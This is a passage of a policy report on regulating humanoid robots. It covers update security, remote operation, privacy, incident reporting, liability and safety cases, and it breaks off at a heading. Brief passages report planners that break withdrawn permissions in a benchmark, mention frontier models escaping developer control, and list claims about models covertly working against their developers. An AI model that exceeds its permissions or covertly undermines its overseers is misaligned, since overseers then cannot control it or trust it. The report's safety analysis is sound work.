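A signature lets the robot check that an update came from the maker and that nobody altered it. This check fails if an intruder steals the maker's signing key, so the maker should require two people to approve each release and send it to a few robots first. Signatures also depend on cryptography that may stop being secure while the robot is still in use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that large technology companies are urging a move to stronger encryption after AI laboratories found new weaknesses. The Act normally requires at least five years of security support, so the robot should be able to switch to a new signature method during that time.

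Makers must also provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. This is more valuable for a humanoid than for a phone, because a maker that can fix a security flaw without replacing the action model can keep most of its evidence about how the robot behaves. The Act makes automatic installation the usual default for consumer products, but the robot should put down its load and sit before it restarts.

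The connection test matters even if the network is reliable, because an attacker can jam it. A robot in a warehouse with excellent Wi-Fi still needs to be able to finish lowering a box if the connection drops.

### How frontier developers' security duties compare

The security duties in frontier AI law mainly protect model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties make sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since a thief could remove its safeguards and run it outside the developer's control.

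Theft of an action model's weights would mostly cost its maker money, although an attacker could study them for weaknesses. The weights are also hard to keep secret when they are stored on a robot in a customer's home. To hurt someone with the robot, an attacker needs control of its commands, and the Unitree flaws made that possible over Bluetooth without any theft of weights. Even perfect security for the reasoning model's weights would not prevent such an attack.

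Protection against tampering carries over to robots much better. Altered weights in a cloud model could affect every robot that uses it, so the robot's maker should ask the model's developer how it would detect a change. The maker also needs to protect updates, commands and operators' accounts just as carefully, which frontier-model duties were not written to do.

### When a person controls the robot from elsewhere

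Some remote operators control a home robot with its owner's permission. Owners of 1X's NEO choose when an operator may take over, and Road to VR reports that they can also list the harder tasks they want done. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. 1X's chief executive has acknowledged that operators will do much of the work at first, according to DroneXL (2025). Early demonstrations were slow, and folding one sweater took two minutes. At that speed, an operator would need an hour to fold 30 items and would see inside the home throughout.

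A good argument for this arrangement is that a person is more likely than current models to recognise an unusual danger, such as a lamp cord caught on a pitcher. An article in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell remote work as the product, with people cleaning homes, hotels and care facilities from miles away. The article also accepts that 1X would need to protect privacy strongly and be open about when someone is controlling the robot.

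TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes critics' fears that someone could use the robot to ransack a home, or that police with a warrant could make an operator search one. These fears are hypothetical, but if the maker can start a session without the owner, a thief with an operator's password might be able to do the same. The maker could require someone to press a button on the robot before each session, and show a light that the operator cannot turn off. Although the button would prevent sessions that some owners would want while the house is empty, this setup seems a reasonable default while the product is new.

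### Whether a remote operator counts as human oversight

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much and stop it safely. The delegated acts have to reflect this in machinery law. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation also requires that the supervisory function, where one is relevant, give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, warn of danger, and let the supervisor stop the machine or move it to a safe position.

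A remote operator who uses the robot to fold laundry is doing the task rather than overseeing it, so the operator's mistakes are also a hazard. The operator cannot feel resistance as a person in the room would. The robot's speed and force limits should therefore apply as strictly to the operator's commands as to the action model's.

Supervising the robot's own work is closer to the legal idea, but delay limits what it can achieve. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. In that second, an arm moving at 0.5 metres a second travels half a metre. A fall takes little longer, so the operator could do almost nothing about one. A camera on the robot's head may also miss a toddler behind its legs, so the operator's view may not be "complete".

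Sharing operators between robots makes this worse. Suppose one operator serves 20 robots, and each needs two minutes of help an hour. The other 19 occupy the operator for 38 minutes of every hour, so a robot that asks for help has about a 63% chance of finding the operator busy. If the operator watches all 20 screens equally, each robot gets three seconds of attention a minute. An operator who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks will probably pay even less attention.

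Remote oversight can work for slow decisions, such as whether to carry out an odd request or how to free a robot stuck behind a chair. Assessors should not count it as protection against falls, collisions or trapped fingers, which need automatic protection on the robot. Before they count it for slower decisions, the maker should show how long robots wait for an operator at the busiest hour and set a maximum number of robots per operator. The assessor can then stage a problem without warning while the operator is handling the usual number of robots, and time how long the robot takes to reach a safe state.

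### Recordings of homes and workplaces

A robot that must avoid a two-year-old has to keep its cameras on whenever it moves. It may also store a map of the rooms to find its way around. It doesn't need to send all of this to the maker, but the maker has a reason to want it. 1X's chief executive has said, "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". According to TechRadar, the company also says it does not sell the data and owners can opt out of having their data used for training.

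1X promises to blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video, and lets owners keep remotely controlled robots out of bedrooms and bathrooms. Both measures help, but a video with blurred faces can still show a prescription on the table or a child's school uniform. The assessor should ask whether the blurring happens on the robot or only after the images reach 1X.

Visitors have usually not agreed to be recorded. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, exempts purely household activities, which may cover the owner but not a company that collects the recordings for its own purposes. The company needs a legal basis for using a visitor's data, and the owner's consent does not count as the visitor's. The company could reasonably argue that the robot has to detect visitors to avoid hitting them, but that argument is much weaker for keeping the video to train a future model. The safest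 default would be to leave recordings of visitors out of training.

Warehouse workers know about the robot, but their consent to being recorded means little because they may not be free to refuse their employer. Recordings made for safety could also easily be used to identify slow workers. A better design would process images on the robot and overwrite them after perhaps 30 seconds, saving a clip only after a stop, a collision or a near miss. The maker would still have evidence about a crushed hand without keeping footage of everyone's shift. Managers should not have access to these clips for performance reviews, and before the robot arrives, the operator should tell workers what it keeps.

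The Cyber Resilience Act limits the data a product may process to what is necessary for its intended purpose, and requires that users be able to delete their data securely and permanently. But the maker defines that purpose and might try to include "improving our models" in it. Deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. China's planned standards would go further on some points, such as requiring data to be destroyed when a robot is scrapped.

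An assessor should not rely on a privacy policy to find out where data goes. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that the G1 they studied sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling its operator. They allege that this breaches the GDPR's rules on legal basis and on informing people, though this is not a regulator's decision. The FCC's listing of foreign-made robots responds to similar fears, but a family would not learn what a robot transmits just by buying an American one.

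The assessor could also monitor the robot's network traffic for a few weeks. Even if the robot encrypts its data, the assessor can see where it sends the data and how much it sends, and compare this with the maker's list while the robot is working, idle and supposedly off. The assessor can then turn off the use of data for training and see whether the traffic changes. A change would not prove that the maker had stopped using the data, so the assessor also needs to inspect the maker's training records. As a further check, a volunteer could visit a test home. The assessor would then ask the maker for every recording of that person, ask it to delete them, and search its storage and training sets for copies a month later.

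## Supervising updates, incidents and liability after sale

A robot that passed every test in January may run a different action model by March, and another company may have changed the cloud model the robot uses for reasoning without telling the robot's maker. Someone has to decide which changes need a new assessment, and someone has to find out when a change has made the robot more dangerous.

### When a change makes a new product

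Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. A software change qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

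Few robot updates would meet all these conditions. Suppose the March update to the action model doubles the risk that the robot brings a box down on someone's hand. It is still not a substantial modification, because the maker planned it. An unplanned update would also fall outside the definition if the remedy were to retrain the model instead of adding a scanner.

The maker must still ensure that robots sold after an update meet the safety requirements. If it has reason to believe that robots already sold do not, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them. If a notified body certified the design, the maker must also tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. But if the maker approved the robot itself, it also assesses the update itself.

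If a developer changes its cloud model without the robot maker's knowledge, the change is unplanned, and on a literal reading of the regulation the developer could count as the manufacturer of every robot affected. A regulator should not rely on this, because the other conditions would rarely be met and the developer might not know it had a robot company as a customer. The regulation also exempts private owners who modify a machine for their own use, so a parent could install unofficial software without anyone having to reassess the robot.

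The AI Act has a broader test for high-risk systems. A change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment requires a new one if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test would suit robots better, but it probably won't apply to them. The article on repeat assessments is not on the list of provisions that the Commission must carry into machinery law, as reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

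### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a method for regulating medical software that changes often. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the product, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls for a description of each change, the tests and pass marks that each must meet, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same basic structure.

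The maker has to follow the plan exactly. Releasing an update that fails a pass mark the maker set in advance would probably require a new application, as would most changes to the plan itself. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and quality systems. The FDA recommends telling users what has changed and how well the device now performs. It also wants plans to state how often updates will come, whether they will install automatically, and whether every device will get the same version.

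A similar plan for the warehouse robot might let the maker retrain the action model to grip soft parcels better, as long as the robot's tasks, speeds and forces stay the same. The maker would have to set the tests and pass marks in advance, and could not lower the pass marks if the new model narrowly failed.

The method is less useful for a home robot sold on the promise that it will keep learning new chores. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and that promise is not specific. Each new kind of chore would usually need its own assessment.

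The FDA's approach also depends on an outside body approving the plan. The agency accepts plans only through procedures in which it makes an affirmative decision. EU machinery law exempts planned changes from its definition of substantial modification, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the plan if the maker is allowed to assess its own robot. A regulator borrowing the American method should require an independent assessor to approve the changes and the tests before the first sale.

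### A benchmark for upgrades and recovery

Researchers have begun to test whether robots cope with changes to their own software. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four planning systems in 125 scenarios in simulated homes. Two imitated well-known designs, one that picks the action most likely to work and one that writes short programs to control the robot. The third only tried to finish the task. The fourth was the third planner with a log and added checks on permissions, software versions and recovery.

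In 25 of the scenarios, the researchers changed one of the robot's abilities partway through a task, for example by withdrawing permission to use it. The planner had to notice the change and check whether its plan was still allowed. In another 25, they introduced faults such as a failed grasp or a blocked path.

| Planner | Detected the upgrade | Broke the new permissions | Finished the task after an upgrade | Finished the task after a fault |
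|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most feasible action | 68% | 28% | 100% | 48% |
| Only tries to finish the task | 40% | 50% | 100% | 48% |
| Writes programs | 40% | 46.7% | 100% | 48% |
| Has added checks | 100% | 0% | 80% | 44% |

An assessor who measured only task success after an upgrade would have preferred any of the first three planners. The added checks, however, reduced the number of tasks the fourth planner completed. It finished 69.6% of its tasks across all 125 scenarios, compared with 88.0% to 89.6% for the others. It also scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans after an upgrade, so it mostly avoided breaking the rules without finding another way to do the job.

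The recovery results are less informative. All four planners, including the one that blindly retried, scored nearly full marks for recovering acceptably. Qin and colleagues conclude that the scenarios were too easy and recommend harder ones in which several faults occur one after another and a bad recovery breaks a rule.

The evidence has other limits. The researchers wrote the rules that defined correct behaviour, and the fourth planner had the checks that the benchmark rewards. The imitated designs were simplified versions, not fully trained systems. The experiment covered only five of the benchmark's seven subjects, and nobody has shown that a good score predicts fewer incidents in real use. The benchmark also tests whether a robot detects changes to its permissions, so it could miss a new action model that keeps every permission but places boxes less carefully.

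The maker of the invented robot can handle planned updates more simply, by never installing one during a task. It cannot control when a rented cloud model changes, so the benchmark's upgrade test is more relevant to those changes.

### Working through an update in March

If the warehouse robot's maker retrains the action model to handle soft parcels, as its plan allows, it should test the robot on rigid boxes again as well as on soft parcels, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Other changes need different tests, and some need approval from outside the company.

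| What changes | Tests to repeat | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Action model, same tasks and limits | Old and new tasks, kneeling and reaching people, trapped hands, dropped loads | The maker's safety engineer, if the approved plan covers the change |
| Cloud reasoning model | Unsafe requests, judgement of danger, delay on the real robot, lost connection | The same engineer, with written details of the change from the model's developer |
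| Balance controller | All tests of stops, pushes, slips, trips and power loss | An independent assessor |
| Detection of people, or limits on speed and force | Approaching people, contact and stopping distance | An independent assessor |
| New tasks, places or users | A new hazard assessment, then whatever tests it calls for | An independent assessor |

The safety engineer should have the authority to refuse a release and should not report to the person responsible for its deadline. The warehouse operator should also agree to the installation date and tell staff what will change.

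The maker can then send the update to 20 robots before the rest. Suppose robots running the old version came too close to someone five times per 1,000 hours. Over ten eight-hour days, the 20 robots work 1,600 hours, so the maker would expect eight events if nothing had changed. A reasonable rule might be to restore the old version if the count reaches 14. If the events are independent, an equally safe update would trigger this rule about 3% of the time, and an update that doubled the rate would trigger it about 73% of the time. The maker should also restore the old version after any serious injury or any failure of a protective stop, whatever the count.

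This small trial could still miss a doubling about a quarter of the time, so the maker should keep counting as it expands the release. It would also provide very little information about serious injuries, because each new version starts with few hours of evidence.

The maker needs to prepare for reversing an update. A secure robot should not install old software with known flaws, so the maker has to keep a tested copy of the old action model that works with the latest security fixes. The maker cannot restore a cloud model that the supplier has withdrawn. If the supplier won't promise to keep the old version available, the robot needs a reduced mode that works without the cloud model. Testing the cloud model with the same few hundred questions every day may reveal a change that the supplier did not announce.

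### Which incidents anyone has to report

Three hypothetical events show which incidents the reporting rules would cover. In the first, a warehouse robot breaks a worker's finger by bringing a box down on it, and the worker stays home for two weeks. In the second, a home robot drops a box beside a two-year-old but hurts nobody. In the third, an update makes 1,000 warehouse robots in several countries worse at detecting kneeling people, and 12 workers at 12 sites bruise their hands.

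Frontier-model laws set short reporting deadlines, but only for incidents that involve severe harm. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours. These deadlines make sense for a model that has been stolen or has escaped its developer's control. None of the three events clearly qualifies as a reportable incident. The reasoning model's developer may not even hear about them, because these laws do not require a robot maker to inform the developer.

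The EU AI Act's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it finds a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is shorter for deaths. The provider reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened, which then has seven days to take appropriate measures (European Commission, *Article 73*).

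If both used all their time, 22 days would pass. A fleet of 1,000 robots running eight hours a day would work 176,000 hours in that time. If the faulty update injured someone every 10,000 hours, about 18 people would be hurt before the authority acted. The maker therefore has to be able to stop an update itself, well before the legal deadline.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes a standard form for serious-incident reports (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025) and describes the reports partly as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But a pattern of minor injuries may never reach the authority, because each injury falls below the reporting threshold. Article 72, which the Commission must also carry into machinery law, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how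 their systems perform throughout their lifetimes. That data should reveal faults shared across a fleet, and perhaps near misses, but only to the provider.

The American crash-reporting order for self-driving cars has a better trigger for reporting. Companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was on shortly beforehand, whether or not the system was to blame, so they cannot delay a report by arguing about the cause. All the reports go to one federal agency, which can then compare crashes from different cities, and the form has a field for the software version. The order does not cover humanoids, but a regulator could write a similar one for them.

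The table applies each duty as if the events had happened where that law applies. It treats the robot as high-risk for Article 73.

| Duty | Crushed finger | Near miss with a child | Same fault across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model laws in California and New York | Probably no report | No report | Probably no report |
| AI Act duty on developers of models with systemic risk | Possibly, if the model contributed and the injury counts as serious | No report | Probably no report for bruises |
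| AI Act Article 73, once machinery law includes it | Yes, if the injury counts as serious | No report | Probably no report for bruises |
| Machinery Regulation, products that break the rules and pose a risk | Only if the maker believes the robot does not comply | The same | Yes, if the maker accepts that the robots do not comply |
| EU accident reports | Yes, from the employer, because the absence exceeds three days | No report, because nobody was hurt | Probably no report for bruises |
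| US workplace reports | To OSHA only after an amputation or hospital admission, but the employer usually records it | Does not apply in homes | No report to OSHA |
| US consumer-product reports | Does not apply to warehouse equipment | Yes, if it suggests a defect that could seriously hurt someone | Only for home robots |
| Self-driving crash order, if a regulator extended it to robots | Yes | No, because there was no contact | Yes, if any contact with a person counts |

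In the EU, people outside the family might never hear about the near miss. Member states must give the Commission data every five years on accidents and serious "close calls" with certain machines, but the Machinery Regulation does not require makers to report close calls to member states. Reporting of the fleet fault depends on the maker deciding that its own robots break the law. Because there are few standards for learned behaviour, the maker could argue that slightly worse detection is still acceptable.

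A regulator could close most of these gaps with two more duties. Makers would report any fault that an update has spread to several robots within two days of confirming it, even if nobody is hurt. They would also submit regular totals of near misses, with operating hours and software versions. A maker with good sensors will record more near misses than one with poor sensors, so the regulator should not simply rank companies by their totals. The robot's maker should also have to tell a supplier if its model may have contributed to an incident.

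### Reporting where robots work

Incident reports are of limited use unless regulators also know how many hours the robots operated. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues for routine reports on deployment. Governance lag is the gap between how quickly companies deploy robots and how quickly public institutions can observe the effects and respond.

Liu divides the lag into three parts. First, governments lack information about where robots work and what they do. Governments then take time to act, partly because authorities responsible for one product or industry have trouble dealing with a chain of model, platform and robot companies. Help for affected workers comes later still. Liu considers the lag the central risk, even though other harms may do more damage, because it determines whether governments can deal with those harms early.

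The argument applies well to updates because the company that controls a shared model may be far from the people its updates affect. Liu proposes that large operators, integrators and platform companies regularly report the model version, responsible companies, site, tasks and operating hours. A safety regulator could use those fields to find every robot with a faulty version and calculate injury rates.

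Most of Liu's proposal, however, concerns work and wages. In a warehouse example, a review would start if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. Liu presents these thresholds as unvalidated illustrations. A safety regulator would need different ones, such as a doubling of near misses after an update.

The evidence that humanoids will spread rapidly is also thin. Liu relies mostly on figures for conventional industrial robots and acknowledges that the cost of equipment, certification and installation may slow humanoids down. Companies could also manipulate the figures they report, and reporting costs could discourage useful small trials. It would make sense to start by requiring only a few data fields from large fleets. Home addresses should stay with the maker, since a regulator can calculate an injury rate without knowing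 which families own robots.

### The minimum log

An investigator needs to know which part of the robot caused an injury. The European Union requires machines to keep a record of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on decisions made by software-based safety systems for one year. If a frozen model does not count as self-evolving, the one-year rule does not cover it. Neither rule clearly covers an action model that has no protective purpose.

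A useful minimum would be:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Versions and settings of every model and controller | To find other robots with the same fault |
| The instruction, and whether an owner, visitor or remote operator gave it | To find out who was in control |
| Everything sent to and received from the reasoning model, with times | To detect a bad decision or a delay |
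| The action model's commands and the joints' actual movements | To separate a bad command from a mechanical fault |
| Detected people, distances, forces and protective stops | To check whether the safety functions worked |
| Camera images from shortly before and after the event | To see what the robot missed |
| Battery, network and fault messages | To rule out a loss of power or connection |

All of these records need a shared clock. Suppose a hand appears under the box 2.0 seconds after the instruction. The box lands at 3.0 seconds, and the reasoning model's stop command reaches the robot at 3.1 seconds. The action model had started a 1.6-second batch of movements at 1.9 seconds, and the robot finishes each batch before accepting a new command. The stop command came too late, but it would have failed even at 2.5 seconds because the robot could not have accepted it until 3.5 seconds, so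 both the late command and the robot's inability to interrupt a batch need to be fixed. If the clock recording the stop command were half a second behind, the log would show the command arriving before the box landed, and the investigator might wrongly blame the robot's maker alone.

The robot's maker should save the cloud model's replies itself, because the developer may delete them. The maker should also store a protected copy of the log away from the robot, in case a fall damages the robot. Routine overwriting of camera footage must also stop after an incident.

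Repairs can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering an AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of an incident's cause. After the finger injury, the maker should therefore take that robot out of service and preserve its software. It can still limit the speed of the other robots while it investigates.

The maker can often correct a software fault with an update. It should keep each affected robot switched off or restricted until the fix is installed, and contact owners whose robots are offline. A faulty joint or a body that is too heavy usually requires a physical repair or a recall. The maker should count how many robots it has fixed, because a robot that never received the update could still injure a child.

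### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. CMS's *Physical AI* explains that the directive treats software and AI as products and makes companies liable without proof of fault. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but courts can ease that burden in complex cases and order companies to disclose evidence. Importers and distributors can be liable too. The directive is more important because the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

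If the robot maker's own action model caused the crushed finger, the worker can claim from the robot maker. If a defect in the rented reasoning model caused it, the worker may be able to claim from both companies. The directive treats a cloud service that a product needs for its functions as a component if the product's maker integrated it or agreed to its integration. When both companies are liable, the worker can recover the full amount from either, and the companies then divide it between themselves.

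The model's developer can try to defend itself by showing that the defect came from the robot's design, for example because the robot did not respond to stop commands until each batch of movements had finished. It might also point to terms in its contract with the robot's maker that ban safety-critical use. Those terms can help the developer recover money from the maker, but they cannot remove the worker's rights under the directive.

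The warehouse operator is usually not liable under this directive unless it substantially modifies the robot. If the operator switches off a scanner or sends untrained staff into the robot's lane, national law on negligence and workplace injuries determines what it owes. If a defect in the robot also contributed to a worker's injury, the operator's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the worker, but the worker's own carelessness can.

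A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of a robot that was safe in January can therefore be liable for harm caused by a defective update in March. It is less clear what counts as a defect in a model that makes occasional mistakes. CMS also asks how far the duty to monitor extends if a product keeps changing after sale.

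The near miss would normally lead to no payment, because nobody was injured. A parent or child might have a claim for psychological harm if a doctor recognised it as a medical condition. In the fleet case, each of the 12 workers could claim for a bruised hand, but few would find it worth the effort. Liability therefore gives the maker little reason to act on these incidents, even though doing so could prevent a worse accident.

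The evidence may also disappear before a claim begins. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the directive normally allows claims for up to ten years after the product went on the market. But the Machinery Regulation requires safety-decision data to be kept for only one year, and allows its use only to show authorities that the machine complies. Lawmakers should require data on recorded injuries to be kept for at least as long as a claim can be brought, and let courts use it.

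## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to allow use

After testing the hypothetical robot, an assessor has many results and no obvious way to combine them. The robot may stop well on a dry floor, and its reasoning model may answer safety questions well, but nobody can show millions of hours of injury-free work. A safety case connects these results to a decision.

### How a safety case works

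The maker starts with a claim, such as that the robot will cause fewer than one serious injury per million working hours in a particular warehouse. The maker then breaks this into smaller claims and gives an argument for why they would together make the main claim true. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or a calculation. Finally, the maker states the remaining doubts, including any results that count against the claim.

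The argument matters because good evidence may not support the claim it is offered for. A certificate may show that a laser scanner reacts within a tenth of a second. That supports the claim that the robot stops in time only if the scanner can detect a kneeling person and the robot can stop without falling over. An assessor who collects certificates without reading the argument may miss these conditions.

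### Safety cases for cars and frontier models

In 2022, Britain's law commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended that companies submit a safety case when they apply to put self-driving vehicles on the road. They also wanted an assessment of how the vehicles would affect different groups of people. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Perlo and colleagues explain that a named company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, is legally liable while the vehicle drives itself. The United Nations' approach to automated driving combines a safety case with an audit of the maker's safety management, physical tests and monitoring on the road.

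Most of this would suit a humanoid robot. The audit is especially useful because it covers whether the company would notice if its argument were wrong. The British standard is harder to copy because housework has no known human injury rate to compare with.

Frontier developers, including Google, use safety cases too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its new outside assessments complement its own safety cases. One of the assessors, the safety lab Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers:

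- Training did not encourage this behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last claim provides some protection if the others are wrong. A robot maker needs something similar, such as logs and near-miss reports that would reveal a bad assumption before someone got hurt. Frontier developers can sometimes show that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, but robot makers can't make this argument because any 70 kg robot can fall on someone.

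### When the maker starts from the answer

The main criticism of safety cases is that makers argue towards a fixed conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could cause harm instead.

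Defenders of safety cases have reasonable replies. Haddon-Cave kept the method but recommended shorter documents, called "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong. Approval by checklist has a similar weakness, because a maker can satisfy every clause of a standard and still miss a danger that the standard leaves out, such as falls in the case of a current checklist for a balancing robot.

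A regulator can also have an outside team write the list of doubts by looking for flaws in the argument. The maker could respond, but only the assessor could mark a doubt as resolved. Every unresolved doubt would have to lead to another test, a tighter limit or a refusal. This seems the best answer to the criticism, but it works only if the outside team can see the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

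### A compact safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the maker claims that the robot will cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours while moving sealed boxes of up to 15 kg between a conveyor and shelves. It will work in marked lanes on a dry, level floor, and only trained adults will enter the building.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People are rarely where the robot could fall on them | Sensors that record every entry to the lane; falls after power cuts at moments the assessor chose | People may enter most often when a robot is in trouble |
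| The robot rarely falls | 30,000 pilot hours without a fall | Wear, a new floor or an update could change the rate |
| It stops before an arm or a box hits someone | Stopping tests with the heaviest load and with kneeling dummies | A hand can slip under a box at the last moment |
| A bad command cannot exceed the limits on speed and force | Testers replace the action model with a program that sends the worst commands they can devise | The robot can lose its balance within those limits |
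| Updates and intruders cannot remove these protections | Outside security tests; refusal of altered updates | Testers may have missed a flaw |

None of these claims depends on the learned models interpreting the scene correctly. The maker can still use the reasoning model to detect people, but the case does not rely on that detection.

The claims about falls show how the argument works with numbers. Suppose someone is close enough to be hit if the robot falls for one minute in each eight-hour shift, or about 0.2% of the time. If the robot falls once every 1,000 hours, it will fall 1,000 times in a million hours, and about two of those falls will happen with someone in reach. If both cause serious injuries, the robot misses its target from falls alone. At one fall every 10,000 hours, the expected number of falls with someone in reach drops to about 0.2.

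A pilot can test that lower rate. By the rule of three, the maker needs 30,000 hours without a fall. Twenty robots working eight hours a day would complete those hours in about six months, while testing the injury claim directly would take them 51 years. The pilot is shorter because the maker also relies on the figure for how often people enter the lane.

That figure could be too low, because people are most likely to approach a robot when it is stuck, which may also be when it is most likely to fall. If people were within reach during 5% of falls, the expected number of such falls would be five per million hours, even at the lower fall rate. The maker can reduce this danger by having staff make the robot sit before they enter the lane, and by fitting a gate that stays locked until the robot is seated.

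### Deciding on the warehouse and the home

Some evidence will always be missing, so assessors need a rule for handling gaps. If a gap leaves a plausible risk that the robot could kill or seriously injure someone, and no practical limit on its use would remove that risk, the assessor should withhold approval. If a limit would remove the risk, the assessor can narrow the conditions of use instead. Evidence can be collected after release if only long use can produce it and the first users' safety doesn't depend on it.

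| Missing evidence | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled stops with the heaviest load | Blocks approval | Blocks approval |
| Where the robot lands if its power fails | Blocks approval | Blocks approval |
| Whether an intruder can disable the stop | Blocks approval | Blocks approval |
| What a fall does to a child or frail adult | Does not apply with only trained adults | Blocks use near them |
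| Detection of kneeling or partly hidden people | Robot places boxes only when the aisle is empty | Robot works only in empty rooms |
| Behaviour on wet floors, rugs or stairs | Dry, level floors only | One floor, without loose rugs |
| Safe handling of hot liquids and chemicals | Sealed boxes only | No hot liquids or chemicals |
| Results from unfamiliar sites | Approval covers the tested site only | Blocks general sale but allows a small trial |
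| The model supplier's permission for this use | Robot works without that model | Blocks approval, unless the robot can do without that model |
| Rate of serious injuries over millions of hours | Follows after release, in stages | Follows after a trial, in stages |
| Effects on attachment and dependence | Does not apply | Follows after release, if the maker does not sell the robot as a companion |

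Once the required evidence was in place, the assessor could approve the warehouse version for a pilot of 20 robots at one site. The operator would keep the lanes closed to visitors and stop the pilot after any fall outside the declared danger zone. Some tests would have to be repeated for a second site with a different floor or shelf layout. The maker could ask to open the aisles to workers once it had test results for kneeling people.

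The assessor should refuse general sale of the home version. The case for warehouse use depends on people rarely being near the robot. In a home, someone might be within reach half the time, so a robot that falls once every 10,000 hours would have about 50 falls with someone in reach in a million hours. Even if only one in ten of those falls caused a serious injury, five people would be seriously hurt, and a two-year-old would probably fare worse than an adult.

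A small trial is easier to defend. Suppose the maker recruits 59 adult-only homes and each uses the robot for three hours a day over 90 days, for a total of about 16,000 hours. At the same fall rate, with people within reach half the time, the trial would have roughly an 8% chance of causing a serious injury. If the robot works only in unoccupied rooms and people are still within reach 5% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.8%. The real figures would probably be higher because homes have more things to trip over.

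The assessor could allow the trial on the second basis, with adults who understand the risk and agree to lock the robot away when children visit. The robot could still fold laundry or tidy the kitchen while its owners were out. Parents of small children would have to wait for a much lighter robot or one that cannot topple, and the maker of either would need to write a new safety case.

### What a regulator can ask for

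A regulator can reasonably demand much of this evidence today. More funding could produce some of the rest, but some gaps cannot currently be closed at any level of spending.

| Evidence | Availability | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Every stop, fall and contact test, including abandoned runs | Now | Robot maker |
| Success and failure rates for each task, on the installed version | Now | Robot maker |
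| Outside security tests of the robot, app and cloud service | Now | Robot maker |
| Unsafe requests the reasoning model accepted and safe ones it refused | Now | Model developer |
| Model versions, dates of changes, delays and outages | Now | Model developer |
| Working hours, lane entries and near misses | Now | Operator; the robot maker for homes |
| Trials in dozens of randomly chosen homes | Possible but costly | Robot maker |
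| Millions of working hours with reliable injury reports | Possible but costly | Robot maker and operators |
| An outside examination of the reasoning model's training and internal tests | Possible but costly | Model developer |
| How often a learned model will misjudge dangers nobody has listed | No method yet | Nobody |
| Proof that a model behaves the same in use as in tests | No method yet | Nobody, though the developer may have partial evidence |
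| A safety score that reliably predicts injuries | No method yet | Nobody; it would need the developer's scores and the operators' injury records |

If a maker cannot get the model developer's evidence, its safety case has to work without the model, as the warehouse case does.

When no method exists to evaluate an item, asking for a document would only encourage makers to produce paperwork. The regulator would do better to require limits that still protect people when the learned model is wrong.

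### Who should do the checking

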